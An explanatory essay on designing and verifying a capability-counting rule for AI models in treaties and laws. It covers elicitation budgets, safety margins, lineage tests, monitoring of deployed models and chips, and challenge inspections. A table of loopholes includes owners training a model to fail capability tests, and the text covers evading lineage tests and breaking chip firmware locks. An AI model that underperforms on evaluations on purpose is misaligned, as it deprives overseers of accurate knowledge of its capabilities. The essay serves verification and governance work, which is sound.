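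Treating open and closed weights differently works well when the main worry is criminals, who can download an open model but have to get past a company's controls to use a closed one. It doesn't work well in a treaty between governments, because a state that wants to cheat can change closed weights as easily as open ones by ordering its own companies to retrain their models.

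## How could a counting rule for AI be written?

A counting rule for latent capability has to specify what it counts, how much effort it assumes someone could spend on unlocking more capability, and what happens when an owner refuses a test or disputes the result. Researchers and regulators have published wording for several of these points, but apparently nobody has combined them into one rule. The rule below is new. Published proposals are credited where they are used, and the remaining clauses, the draft wording and the example scores are invented.

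### The formula and an example

The rule gives each model an attributed capability, A, which depends on the reference budget, B:

A(B) = max S(m) + u

S(m) is the model's score on an agreed test after a change m. Testers take the highest score they find among changes within budget B, including no change. The margin u allows for better changes within that budget that the testers missed. A model is over the limit if A(B) reaches the threshold.

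Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 38 as deployed. It scores 47 with tools, and 52 with tools and more compute per task. Fine-tuning it with 0.5% as much compute as its original training, while keeping the tools and extra compute per task, raises the score to 63.

| Changes that the budget covers | A(B) with u = 0 | With u = 5 | With u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 43 | 48 |
| Tools | 47 | 52 | 57 |
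| Tools and more computing | 52 | 57 | 62 (over) |
| Tools, more computing and the fine-tune | 63 (over) | 68 (over) | 73 (over) |

If the budget covers the fine-tune, the model is over the limit whatever the margin. If the budget covers only tools and more computing, the model is over the limit only if the margin is 8 or more. The owner would therefore argue for a budget of 0.4%. But the jump from 52 to 63 is partly a result of testing only one size of fine-tune. A fine-tune with half the compute might score 58, and a margin of 2 would then put the model over the limit.

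### How large should the margin be?

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative margins. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who rely on a model's lack of ability must show a large margin, because later changes such as better scaffolding could make the model dangerous.

The simplest margin is a fixed number of points for every model. A drafter could get the same effect by lowering the threshold, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that conservative thresholds can make up for weak elicitation. However, a fixed margin gives the owner no reason to help the testers. In the example, a team with only a customer account could not run the fine-tune and would miss 11 points. A fairer rule would use a margin of at least 11 points for a team without fine-tuning access and perhaps 5 for a team with full access.

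Past errors could help set these figures. The EU's code of practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says a company's safety margin should take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. An agreement could record by how many points later teams with the same budget beat earlier official scores. If the improvement was 7 points or less in 18 of 20 cases, a 7-point margin would have been enough 90% of the time. No such record exists yet, so the first margins would be guesses.

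### What counts as one model?

Counting each set of weights separately is precise, because an inspector can compare two files exactly. But any fine-tune creates a new set. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Nobody could test them all, and an owner could escape an unwelcome count by changing a few weights.

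A rule could also count a model together with its tools. This is closest to what people use, but one model may run in thousands of products whose tools change every week. Counting them together is unnecessary because the formula already treats tools as changes to the model. It can do the same with the other enhancements listed in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), such as having a model choose among several answers or fine-tuning it on data it generated.

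The best unit to count is probably a family, meaning a base model and its derivatives. A drafter could adapt the definition of "covered model derivative" in California's vetoed SB 1047. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, a derivative could be an unmodified copy, a copy fine-tuned with less than a set amount of compute, a copy changed in some other way after training, or a copy combined with other software. The EU's code similarly uses "model" to cover all the versions that together create a risk, including those with few or no safeguards.

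A family needs a boundary, because enough retraining turns any derivative into a different model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, propose drawing it by behaviour. Testers would measure the original and the altered model on several broad capabilities and add up the differences:

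d = Σ |Oᵢ − Aᵢ|

Oᵢ is the original model's level in capability i, and Aᵢ is the altered model's level. The altered model counts as new if d exceeds a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers. They chose broad capabilities so that a model that improves at only a few tasks still counts as the same model. That may suit the EU, which regulates general-purpose models, but it is the wrong test for a limit on one dangerous skill, because a virology fine-tune could leave d almost unchanged. The formula also treats a lost skill the same as a gained one.

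Compute is an easier way to draw the boundary, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) considers it unclear whether compute captures the distinctions that matter. The paper also raises the question of whether changing a model's activation functions, the simple formulas that process signals inside the network, creates a new model if the weights stay the same. A counting rule can avoid that question by treating the edit as one more change m.

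The reference budget, B, could set the boundary of a model family. A derivative would stay in the family as long as the changes to the base model cost no more than B in total, because the family's count already allows for changes of that size. If the changes cost more, the derivative would need its own test, and until then it would count for at least as much as its family.

One test could also cover models that a company trains side by side in different sizes. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models lets the company concentrate on Opus, the largest, if it protects the other two similarly. A counting rule could give all three the strongest model's count and let the owner pay for separate tests if it wants a lower count for the others.

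### How large should the reference budget be?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that testers should put in about as much work as a motivated bad actor would. It also says that there is no clear stopping point, because someone can always improve the model further. It describes trying harder than the likely attackers would as probably too conservative, and leaves the right amount of effort an open question.

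A drafter could set the budget as a share of the original training compute, as in the example. This is simple, but it means assuming that an attacker has more compute when the model is larger. Half a percent of 10^26 FLOP is 5 × 10^23, while half a percent of 10^23 FLOP is only 5 × 10^20, although the same group might attack either model. A fixed budget makes more sense when the limit is meant to address misuse.

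A law aimed at criminals could define the budget by describing a team. The EU's code describes outside hackers this way, as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This description sets how well companies must protect their weights, so a drafter would have to adapt it to fine-tuning. A budget in money can also buy more compute than the drafter intended. At $2 an hour for an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, $1 million buys about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than a third of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b, though a real team would spend much of its money on staff and data.

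A state has far more money, so a treaty should base the budget on what a state could do unnoticed. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s can perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 30 days. If the example model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its fine-tune took 2.5 × 10^22, which would fit within that budget. A state might run several such groups or run them for longer, so negotiators would have to decide how much hidden computing to assume.

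Data and skill are harder to specify. A reasonable clause would define the attacker as having all public data, any data they could buy or generate within the budget, and staff who can repeat any published method. It should also specify whether the cost of a change includes discovering it. If a developer runs 40 experiments to find one working fine-tune, discovery costs 40 times as much as the fine-tune. Anyone who then learns the method can skip the search, so the rule should count the cost of repeating the change.

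### What if there is no usable test result?

The EU's guidelines already fall back on fixed compute thresholds when a modifier does not know the original model's compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Scher and colleagues are stricter with an owner who does not cooperate. Under their draft, inspectors can refuse to allow a training run if they do not get enough access to the training data. Any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits is also presumed to be aimed at superintelligence.

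A mild fallback for a capability rule would give an untested model the highest count of any tested model trained with no more compute than it. This resembles START I's 40 percent rule, which based a missile's minimum warhead count on the weight it could lift. The fallback would be fair to an owner whose test failed for technical reasons, but it would reward an owner who refuses the test to hide a strong model. If the highest count among comparable models is 58, the owner of the example model gains by refusing a test that would give it a count of 63.

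A refusal should therefore put the model over the limit, and the mild fallback should apply only when a test fails through no fault of the owner. If the test works but the result is imprecise, the rule could use the upper end of the statistical range. A score of 52, plus or minus 4 points, would count as 56, before adding a margin for missed methods.

### How could an owner earn a lower count?

An owner might remove a dangerous skill from a model and ask for a lower count. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that people can get around data filtering and unlearning by supplying the missing knowledge later.

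Refusing all credit for converted models would be simple but would give owners no reason to convert them. An agreed list of acceptable methods would be predictable, but the dispute over American submarine launch tubes showed that a listed method may still be easy to reverse. The better option is to repeat the whole test on the converted model and use the new result.

Testers would have to try to restore the skill with every method the budget allows. Suppose the owner of the example model retrains it without the dangerous material, and the same fine-tune now raises its score only to 53. With a margin of 5, the model counts as 58 and passes. If the testers then supply relevant documents and the score rises to 56, the model counts as 61 and fails, so a rule that required only fine-tuning would have wrongly passed it.

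The lower count should apply only to the converted model. If the owner keeps the original, the original should continue to count as before.

### When should testers count again?

A rule could require recounts both on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, and after particular events. A fixed schedule leaves little room for dispute, but a new method could make a count wrong the week after a test. Recounts after events can catch such a change sooner, but parties could argue about whether the event occurred.

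The EU's code has a helpful way of choosing the events. A company's risk report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs. The company therefore names the triggers before it has an interest in denying them. Stelling and colleagues quote a weaker promise from one company's framework, under which the company "may" test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress outpaces its safety buffer, but is also free to do nothing.

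For a counting rule, the triggers could be:

- a new method of training, prompting or using tools
- further training that adds up to a set share of the budget
- the publication or theft of the weights, if this gives new attackers access
- a higher score that another team has reproduced within the budget.

Scher and colleagues would have their treaty's technical body watch for new elicitation methods, because a better way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. Such a method could make hundreds of counts out of date at once. Testers could first try it on a few reference models, then add the typical gain to every other model's count until that model is retested. If the typical gain is 6 points, the example model without its fine-tune would rise from 57 to 63 and be over the limit until it is retested. This would needlessly restrict some models for a few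 weeks, so the clause should also set a deadline for retesting.

The margin should cover gradual progress between recounts. If the best score within a fixed budget typically rises by 8 points a year, recounting every six months requires 4 extra points of margin.

### How should disputes be settled?

When a count is based on a maximum, a single reproducible result can prove it too low. If a rival says that the example model can reach 63 and a neutral team repeats the result within the budget, the model's count has to rise. The parties can then argue only about how much of the budget the change used, whether the test was valid and how large the margin should be. They need good records to resolve these points. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends documenting the elicitation and giving the report and the transcripts of each run to independent reviewers.

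The rule also needs an interim count while the dispute continues. Using the lower figure would give the owner a reason to delay, and using the higher one would let a rival block a model with a baseless claim. As a compromise, the higher figure could apply for 30 days once the challenger has given the neutral team a recipe and evidence that it works. The team should keep the recipe secret because it may be dangerous.

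Scher and colleagues would give a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days is enough to answer a question about records but not to retest a model. Their draft also requires the treaty's council to agree by consensus before a challenge inspection. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. A capability rule would work better if the neutral team could raise a count without the owner's consent.

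### Splitting and relabelling

If a rule required a recount only after a single fine-tune that used more than 0.5% of the original compute, an owner could run four fine-tunes of 0.4% each, or 1.6% in total, without triggering a recount. To close a similar gap in compute thresholds, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards the threshold when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute "in one instance or in the aggregate".

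They chose 15% because published results imply that 14.4% more training compute reduces a model's error in predicting text by about 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliable improvement. They wanted to catch retraining disguised as fine-tuning without burdening small developers. Crossing the 15% line would cost over $15 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, then the American threshold. But their figure concerns general ability, and they acknowledge that much smaller fine-tunes can greatly improve performance on particular tasks.

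A capability rule should keep their wording about totals but use a much smaller number. Suppose the last count allowed for 0.5% of further training from the base model. If someone has already used 0.4%, the next person can add another 0.5%, bringing the total to 0.9%, well beyond what the testers considered. Requiring a recount after a quarter of the budget, or 0.125%, would keep that excess small enough for the margin to cover.

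Relabelling is the reverse problem, in which the owner presents a derivative as a new model to escape its history. The EU's draft guidelines would have treated a company's modified version of its own model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original compute, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final version never treats a provider's further training of its own model as a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so a company cannot restart its compute total by renaming the model.

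The draft by Scher and colleagues closes a related loophole by counting all further training of models older than the treaty as post-training. Otherwise, an owner could call that training pretraining and claim a limit ten times as high.

Model expansion and distillation make it harder to trace where a model came from. In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parts to a trained model and trains the larger result, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute. In distillation, the new model need not share any weights with the old one. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a company could train a large model, never release it, and sell a smaller one distilled from it. They suggest either regulating the smaller model whenever the larger one is above the compute threshold or making the threshold ten times lower for distilled models. A capability rule could instead give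 the smaller model the larger model's count until testers have measured the smaller one.

The table gives draft wording for these gaps and others.

| Clause | Way round it | Wording that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Rename a derivative, sell it to another company or add new parts to it | A model belongs to the family of any model from whose weights its training started, in whole or in part, whatever its name or owner. |
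| Unit | Distil a hidden model into a smaller one | A model trained substantially on another model's outputs has that model's count until testers measure its own. |
| Budget | Add the cost of failed experiments so that a cheap change looks expensive | The cost of a change is what it would cost to repeat with a known recipe. |
| Attributed capability | Submit a version with strong safeguards, or train the model to fail the test | Testers choose the version, may retrain it, and use tasks that the owner has not seen. |
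| Fallback | Cooperate so slowly that the test never ends | A test that the owner has delayed for more than 60 days counts as refused. |
| Lower count | Show inspectors a converted copy and keep the original | A conversion does not change the count of any unconverted copy. |
| Recount | Split one fine-tune into several | The costs of all changes since the last count add up, whoever made them. |
| Recount | Keep a better training method secret | The owner must disclose to the testers every method it knows that would raise the score, published or not. |
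| Disputes | Make repeated baseless challenges | A challenge has no effect until the challenger supplies a recipe and results, and a failed recipe cannot support a second challenge. |

Some of this wording depends on facts that an owner can hide. "Substantially" would also need a numerical threshold, because the web contains a lot of AI-written text and almost any new model learns from some of it.

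### The same clauses for a locked chip

Suppose an agreement allows 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and a company holds 100 H100s whose firmware limits them to 10% of their full speed. The locked chips count as 10 H100-equivalents, which is within the limit, but they would count as 100 at full speed. In the formula, S is the chips' combined speed and m is a change to the firmware. The margin can be close to zero because the manufacturer knows the hardware's maximum speed.

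| Clause | How it applies to the chip |
|---|---|
| Unit | All chips that accept the same firmware, since one unlocking program may work on all of them |
| Reference budget | The cost of breaking the lock once, plus the cost of installing the new firmware on every chip |
| Attributed capability | 100 if someone could break the lock within the budget; 10 if not |
| Fallback | Full speed if the owner refuses an examination or the engineers cannot agree |
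| Lower count | Only for circuits that the manufacturer has permanently disconnected, or for a lock that has withstood a serious attack |
| Recount | A leaked signing key, a published way to break the lock or a new firmware release |
| Disputes | One chip running at full speed on altered firmware settles the count for the type |

The size of the budget matters even more here than for the model, since the count can't fall between 10 and 100. If breaking the lock costs $2 million, a budget of $1 million gives a count of 10 and a budget of $3 million gives a count of 100. The rule should compare the budget with the total cost, although an owner might prefer to use the cost per chip. The same work would cost $20,000 per chip for a stock of 100 chips but only $20 per chip for a stock of 100,000. If the company's government can order the manufacturer to sign new firmware, unlocking costs almost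 nothing, and the chips should count at full speed under any budget.

An owner could also divide the chips among several sites so that each site stays below 16. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids owners from splitting up their chips, or moving unmonitored chips between sites, to avoid monitoring. With that wording and full-speed counting, all 100 chips would have to go to a monitored site.

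## How could an inspector check the count?

An inspector would start from the owner's declaration of its models and chips and confirm that the declared items are the real ones. The inspector would then test some of the models, monitor for later changes, and visit at short notice when something looked wrong. Inspectors could already identify a declared model well, and with some investment they could test one securely. But they have no reliable way to notice a small, undeclared fine-tune.

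### What the owner declares

For each model, the owner would declare its family, its training compute, any training since the last count and the location of every copy. For each chip, it would declare the type, serial number, location and owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, points out that declaring which chips you own is less sensitive than declaring what you use them for. There is a precedent for sharing sensitive locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

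The paper divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strengthening the other three adds little.

Declared chips are fairly easy to confirm by sampling. If 100 of a site's 10,000 declared chips are missing, checking for 300 of the declared chips at random by serial number gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling can't find chips that the owner never declared. To find those, inspectors would have to track chips from factory to destruction, and chips sold before the agreement would be hard to trace.

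### Fixing and tracing a set of weights

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common kind, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one weight gives a different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. An owner can therefore hand over the hash and keep the weights. When testers later load the weights, they compute the hash again and check whether it matches.

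The hash of a model's main file can stay the same after a fine-tune, because the fine-tune may be in a separate file that the program adds to the original weights as it loads them. The 13-number correction of Morris and colleagues, for example, takes up 26 bytes and would leave the main file unchanged. The declaration therefore has to include a hash of every file that the program loads. A hash can also change when the model has barely changed, for instance when the owner rounds the weights to save memory.

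If the hashes differ, the inspector needs a lineage test to judge whether one model derives from another. A rule that counts models by family depends on such tests. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a network's internal units have no natural order. If two models started from separate random weights, similar units should appear in the same positions only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether their positions match more often than chance would explain.

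Among 210 pairs of models, the test identified all 69 related pairs. It also recognised a model after further training equal to 37.5% of the original, far more than any small fine-tune. An owner can defeat the test by shuffling the units, which does not affect how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first puts the units back in matching order. It identified every related pair they tried, including some in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch, but unlike the first test, it does not give an exact probability of error.

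*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a lineage test that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes. It identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in the main test and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. These samples are so small that the results are still compatible with missing a fifth of derivatives and falsely matching almost 3% of unrelated pairs. The tool also missed a derived model whose developer had expanded the parent from 32 layers to 48.

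Most lineage tests give a yes or no for each pair of models. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared over 110 pairs and could also distinguish models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated models, which earlier tests often confused. That would help an inspector apply a rule that gives every model in a series the strongest one's count.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a weaker test for an inspector who can only send prompts to a model. The inspector gives both models random prompts, counts how often they produce the same next word or word fragment, and compares the result with the agreement between unrelated models.

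| Test | Access needed | Results | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | All the weights | Found 69 of 69 related pairs | Shuffled units, unless the second test is used |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 of 13 parents; no false matches in 107 | Added layers; some deliberate disguises |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Questions only | Found 80–90% of derivatives; 90–95% of its matches were correct | An owner who knows the test and adapts to it |

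Disguising a model's lineage may be hard to do without damaging the model. *SELF* (2025) reports that attempts to evade its lineage test made the model much less useful and changed its fingerprint only slightly. This result covers only the attacks tested in the paper, and a state could put more effort into developing better ones.

Tests that compare weights cannot detect distillation. To find out that a small model learned from a hidden larger one, inspectors would need training records or an employee willing to tell them. A small fine-tune, however, changes the weights so little that inspectors can easily recognise the derivative if they have its weights.

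### Choosing which models to test

Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so inspectors would test a sample. Suppose an owner declares 200 models, five of which exceed the limit, and the inspectors test 40 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the five is

1 − (160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 68%

The fraction is the chance that all five are among the 160 models that nobody tests.

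Capability tests also miss some violations. If the test misses a third of the violations it examines, the chance of catching at least one drops to 51%.

| Test | Chance of a catch with 40 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never misses a violation | 68% | 90 |
| Misses a third of violations | 51% | 135 |

The test can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of compliant models, and the 40 tested models include, on average, one violator and 39 compliant models, inspectors can expect about 0.7 correct alarms and two false ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged models would exceed the limit. Even if all 40 models complied, there would be an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

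Inspectors could retest flagged models and accuse the owner only if the second test also flags the model. If the errors in the two tests are independent, about 82% of the models flagged twice are real violators, but the chance of confirming any violation falls from 51% to 37%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a second team using the same methods will tend to miss the same skills. A different team using different methods would be a better check.

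Better selection helps more than extra tests. If inspectors could use compute records and quick benchmarks to narrow the 200 models to 100 without losing any of the five violators, 40 tests that never miss a violation would have a 93% chance of catching at least one violator. Better selection would also save money, since 40 tests at $3 million each, in line with METR's target, would cost $120 million.

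None of these percentages apply to an undeclared model, which has no chance of being in the sample.

### Fine-tuning a model without taking it away

The owner of a closed model will not give inspectors the weights to fine-tune. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar "trusted cluster", in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips so it can trust the results, while the owner's side controls everything that leaves the building so it can be confident that the weights stay inside. That control might require a metal enclosure around the whole room to block radio signals.

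A fine-tuning test there could go as follows:

1. The owner brings the weights in encrypted form. The facility decrypts them and checks their hash against the declaration.
2. The inspectors load tasks and training data that the owner cannot see.
3. They try prompts, tools and fine-tuning up to the reference budget.
4. A short form leaves the building with the highest score, its margin of error and the budget used.
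5. Both sides watch the operators erase the encryption keys and destroy the drives.

The short form protects the weights well. An inspector who took out one kilobyte per test would need 70 million tests to steal the weights of a 70-gigabyte model. But a 26-byte correction would fit on the form, and the owner, who already has the original weights, could use a leaked correction to unlock the forbidden skill. The form should therefore allow only a few fixed entries, such as a score rounded to the nearest point.

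Good elicitation requires reading failed attempts and thinking of fixes. A fixed program does this badly, but human testers will remember what they saw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests isolating volunteer testers or using AI agents, whose memory the operators can wipe. The agents would need to be good at elicitation, and both sides would have to trust them.

An owner that refuses to let its weights leave its own data centre, even encrypted, might instead run the fine-tune itself on the inspectors' instructions. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check this work. The owner records hashes of intermediate results throughout the training, and the inspector picks some blocks of the calculation and repeats them in a protected part of a processor. This could expose an owner who skipped part of the training. But the owner could end up with a copy of the more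 dangerous model, so this method suits mild tests better than serious ones.

Even in a neutral facility, letting either side keep the altered copy is a problem, because the owner would gain a forbidden model or the inspectors would have stolen most of the original. Destroying the copy is the safest choice, and its destruction is easier to trust here than elsewhere because it has never left the building. The facility should still keep the recipe and the hash of the altered weights in case the owner disputes the result. It could encrypt both so that reading them requires a key from each side.

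Parts of this already exist. AISI has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined, using security features built into chips. But nobody appears to have built a neutral data centre that two rival states trust.

### Is the tested model still the one in use?

A company could submit one model for testing and serve customers another. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not fit the weights Meta had published. These mismatches are not necessarily cheating, since many providers compress models to save money.

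The cheapest way to notice a change in a model is to send it the same short prompt repeatedly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends only the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. These vary a little between requests, so the test compares averages over ten requests. In the paper's experiments, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Testing one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

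The method scored 0.915 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did worse on LoRA fine-tuning, which someone changing a model with little compute would probably use. It also requires the service to reveal probabilities, which only 23% of the services available through one large marketplace did.

If an inspector tested a service every hour and accepted a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, an unchanged model would set off about 88 false alarms a year. Real but harmless changes would also set off alarms. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months, and at six of the ten providers they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per service per year. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new server software, so an alarm is a reason to run a stronger test.

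*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check a model's output against a trusted copy of the model. A model chooses each token partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. If the company and the inspector use the same seed, the trusted copy should produce almost the same text. In the paper's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched, and 300 tokens were enough to detect a heavily compressed model almost without error. The remaining differences come from rounding, which varies between types of chip, so small changes to the model are harder to detect when the company and the inspector use different hardware. For a closed model, the trusted copy would have to be in the neutral data centre.

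Compression is a cruder change than a careful fine-tune, so those results do not show how small a fine-tune the method could catch. A mathematical proof that the right model produced an answer would be stronger evidence, but takes far too long. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, or roughly nine days for a 300-token answer.

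A dishonest company might also recognise the inspector's account and route its requests to the approved model while other customers get a different one. To avoid being recognised, inspectors can buy access through ordinary accounts and ask everyday questions. But they still see only the public service, and a state that has fine-tuned a model for its own hackers has no reason to offer it there.

### Watching the chips

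To find private use, inspectors have to watch the hardware or the people who run it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. The paper covers work that takes thousands of chips several months. The last column of the table applies its reasoning to a much smaller job, an undeclared fine-tune on 16 chips inside a declared data centre.

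| Layer | How ready it is | What it would show about the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips, which sign a record of their work | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough | A record of the training, if nobody has broken the security |
| Network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Possibly unexplained traffic, if the fine-tune uses a tapped link |
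| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Needs research and large-scale installation | Probably nothing, because the signal is smaller than the error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Something only if one of a few people reports it |
| Staff interviews | Could start soon | Little, unless inspectors happen to question the right person |
| National intelligence agencies | Already at work | Something only with a well-placed source or intercepted messages |

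The chip-based layer would reveal the most but is the hardest to trust. The paper cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD. Hardware security flaws often can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Harack and colleagues propose two systems that rely on the neutral data centre. In the first, security features that already exist in some chips produce hashes of the code, data and weights used. In the second, new network equipment produces hashes of all the traffic. The owner later reveals the real data inside the neutral data centre, where a program checks it against the hashes and the rules. They conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They suggest that the network equipment might take only months to develop. *Verifying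 International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, because much of the equipment that connects AI chips is proprietary or built into the same package.

Either system could in principle expose a fine-tune in a data centre it covers. With the first, the chip's record would show weights that don't match any declaration. With the second, a fine-tune that stays inside one server might appear only as some data going in and a small file coming out. Neither system covers a computer that inspectors don't know about, and according to the Oxford report, the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as AI chips.

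Small training runs are the hardest to detect because they leave less evidence of every kind. A fine-tune that runs on 16 H100s for a week uses 0.016% of the computing that a data centre with 100,000 H100s can do in that time. If inspectors can account for the data centre's computing only to within 1%, about 60 such fine-tunes could run at once without being noticed. If inspectors rerun a random 1% of the declared jobs to see whether the results match, they have a 1% chance of picking a job that hides a fine-tune.

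Fine-tuning also takes fewer people than training a large model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. A training project of that size has many potential whistleblowers, but a fine-tune may need only a handful of people, whom a government can choose for their loyalty. There is no new building for a satellite to photograph either.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit to a particular site because of a suspicion. The suspicion might come from an employee's tip, a service whose answers have changed, or a leaked file that a lineage test links to a declared model.

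On arrival, the inspectors would ask the owner to stop the machines and preserve the logs. They would hash every weight file they find and compare the hashes with the declaration. If a file is undeclared, they would run a lineage test and perhaps send it to the neutral data centre for a capability test. They could also compare the logs with power records and interview the staff separately.

Speed matters much more than it does with missiles, because someone could copy the weights elsewhere and delete the originals within minutes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows five days for an explanation. Inspectors would do better to look for things that are hard to remove in that time, such as undeclared chips, gaps in the logs or a network that does not match the plans.

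Inspectors will often find something ambiguous, such as a missing log that could result from a fault. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends increasingly severe responses, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation and closer monitoring to a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. Escalating gradually is sensible because the tests would produce many false alarms. But a small fine-tune can be finished before the second step, so a rule that relies on warning would have to include the power to stop a suspected site early.

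### Who would do the checking?

Rival states could inspect each other directly, as the United States and Russia did under New START, or they could appoint a third party. An owner may trust a third party more because it has less reason to steal the model. But a new organisation takes time to set up and has no spies of its own. One compromise is a national inspection office that employs citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

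Most people with experience testing leading models work for the developers, government institutes such as AISI, or small research groups such as METR. Outside groups have had little time with new models. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and eight days for SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before Anthropic released it. A week is enough to run prepared questions but well short of the 20 working days in the EU's code.

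*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic pledged to take in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. That month more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that no developer own or govern the evaluators, that payment never depend on the findings, that evaluators control what they publish, and that they disclose what access they had. The last condition is especially useful for a count, because a low score means little if nobody knows whether the testers could fine-tune the model.

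OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. By early December, the head of research at one of the four, Apollo Research, had complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced the scope of Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The plan had been for six Apollo evaluators to spend four months at the company. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation.

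Whoever is right, the dispute shows the weakness of voluntary access. The developer decides what the evaluators see, and the evaluators can do little except object or leave. A treaty or law would have to specify the access in advance, including the right to fine-tune.
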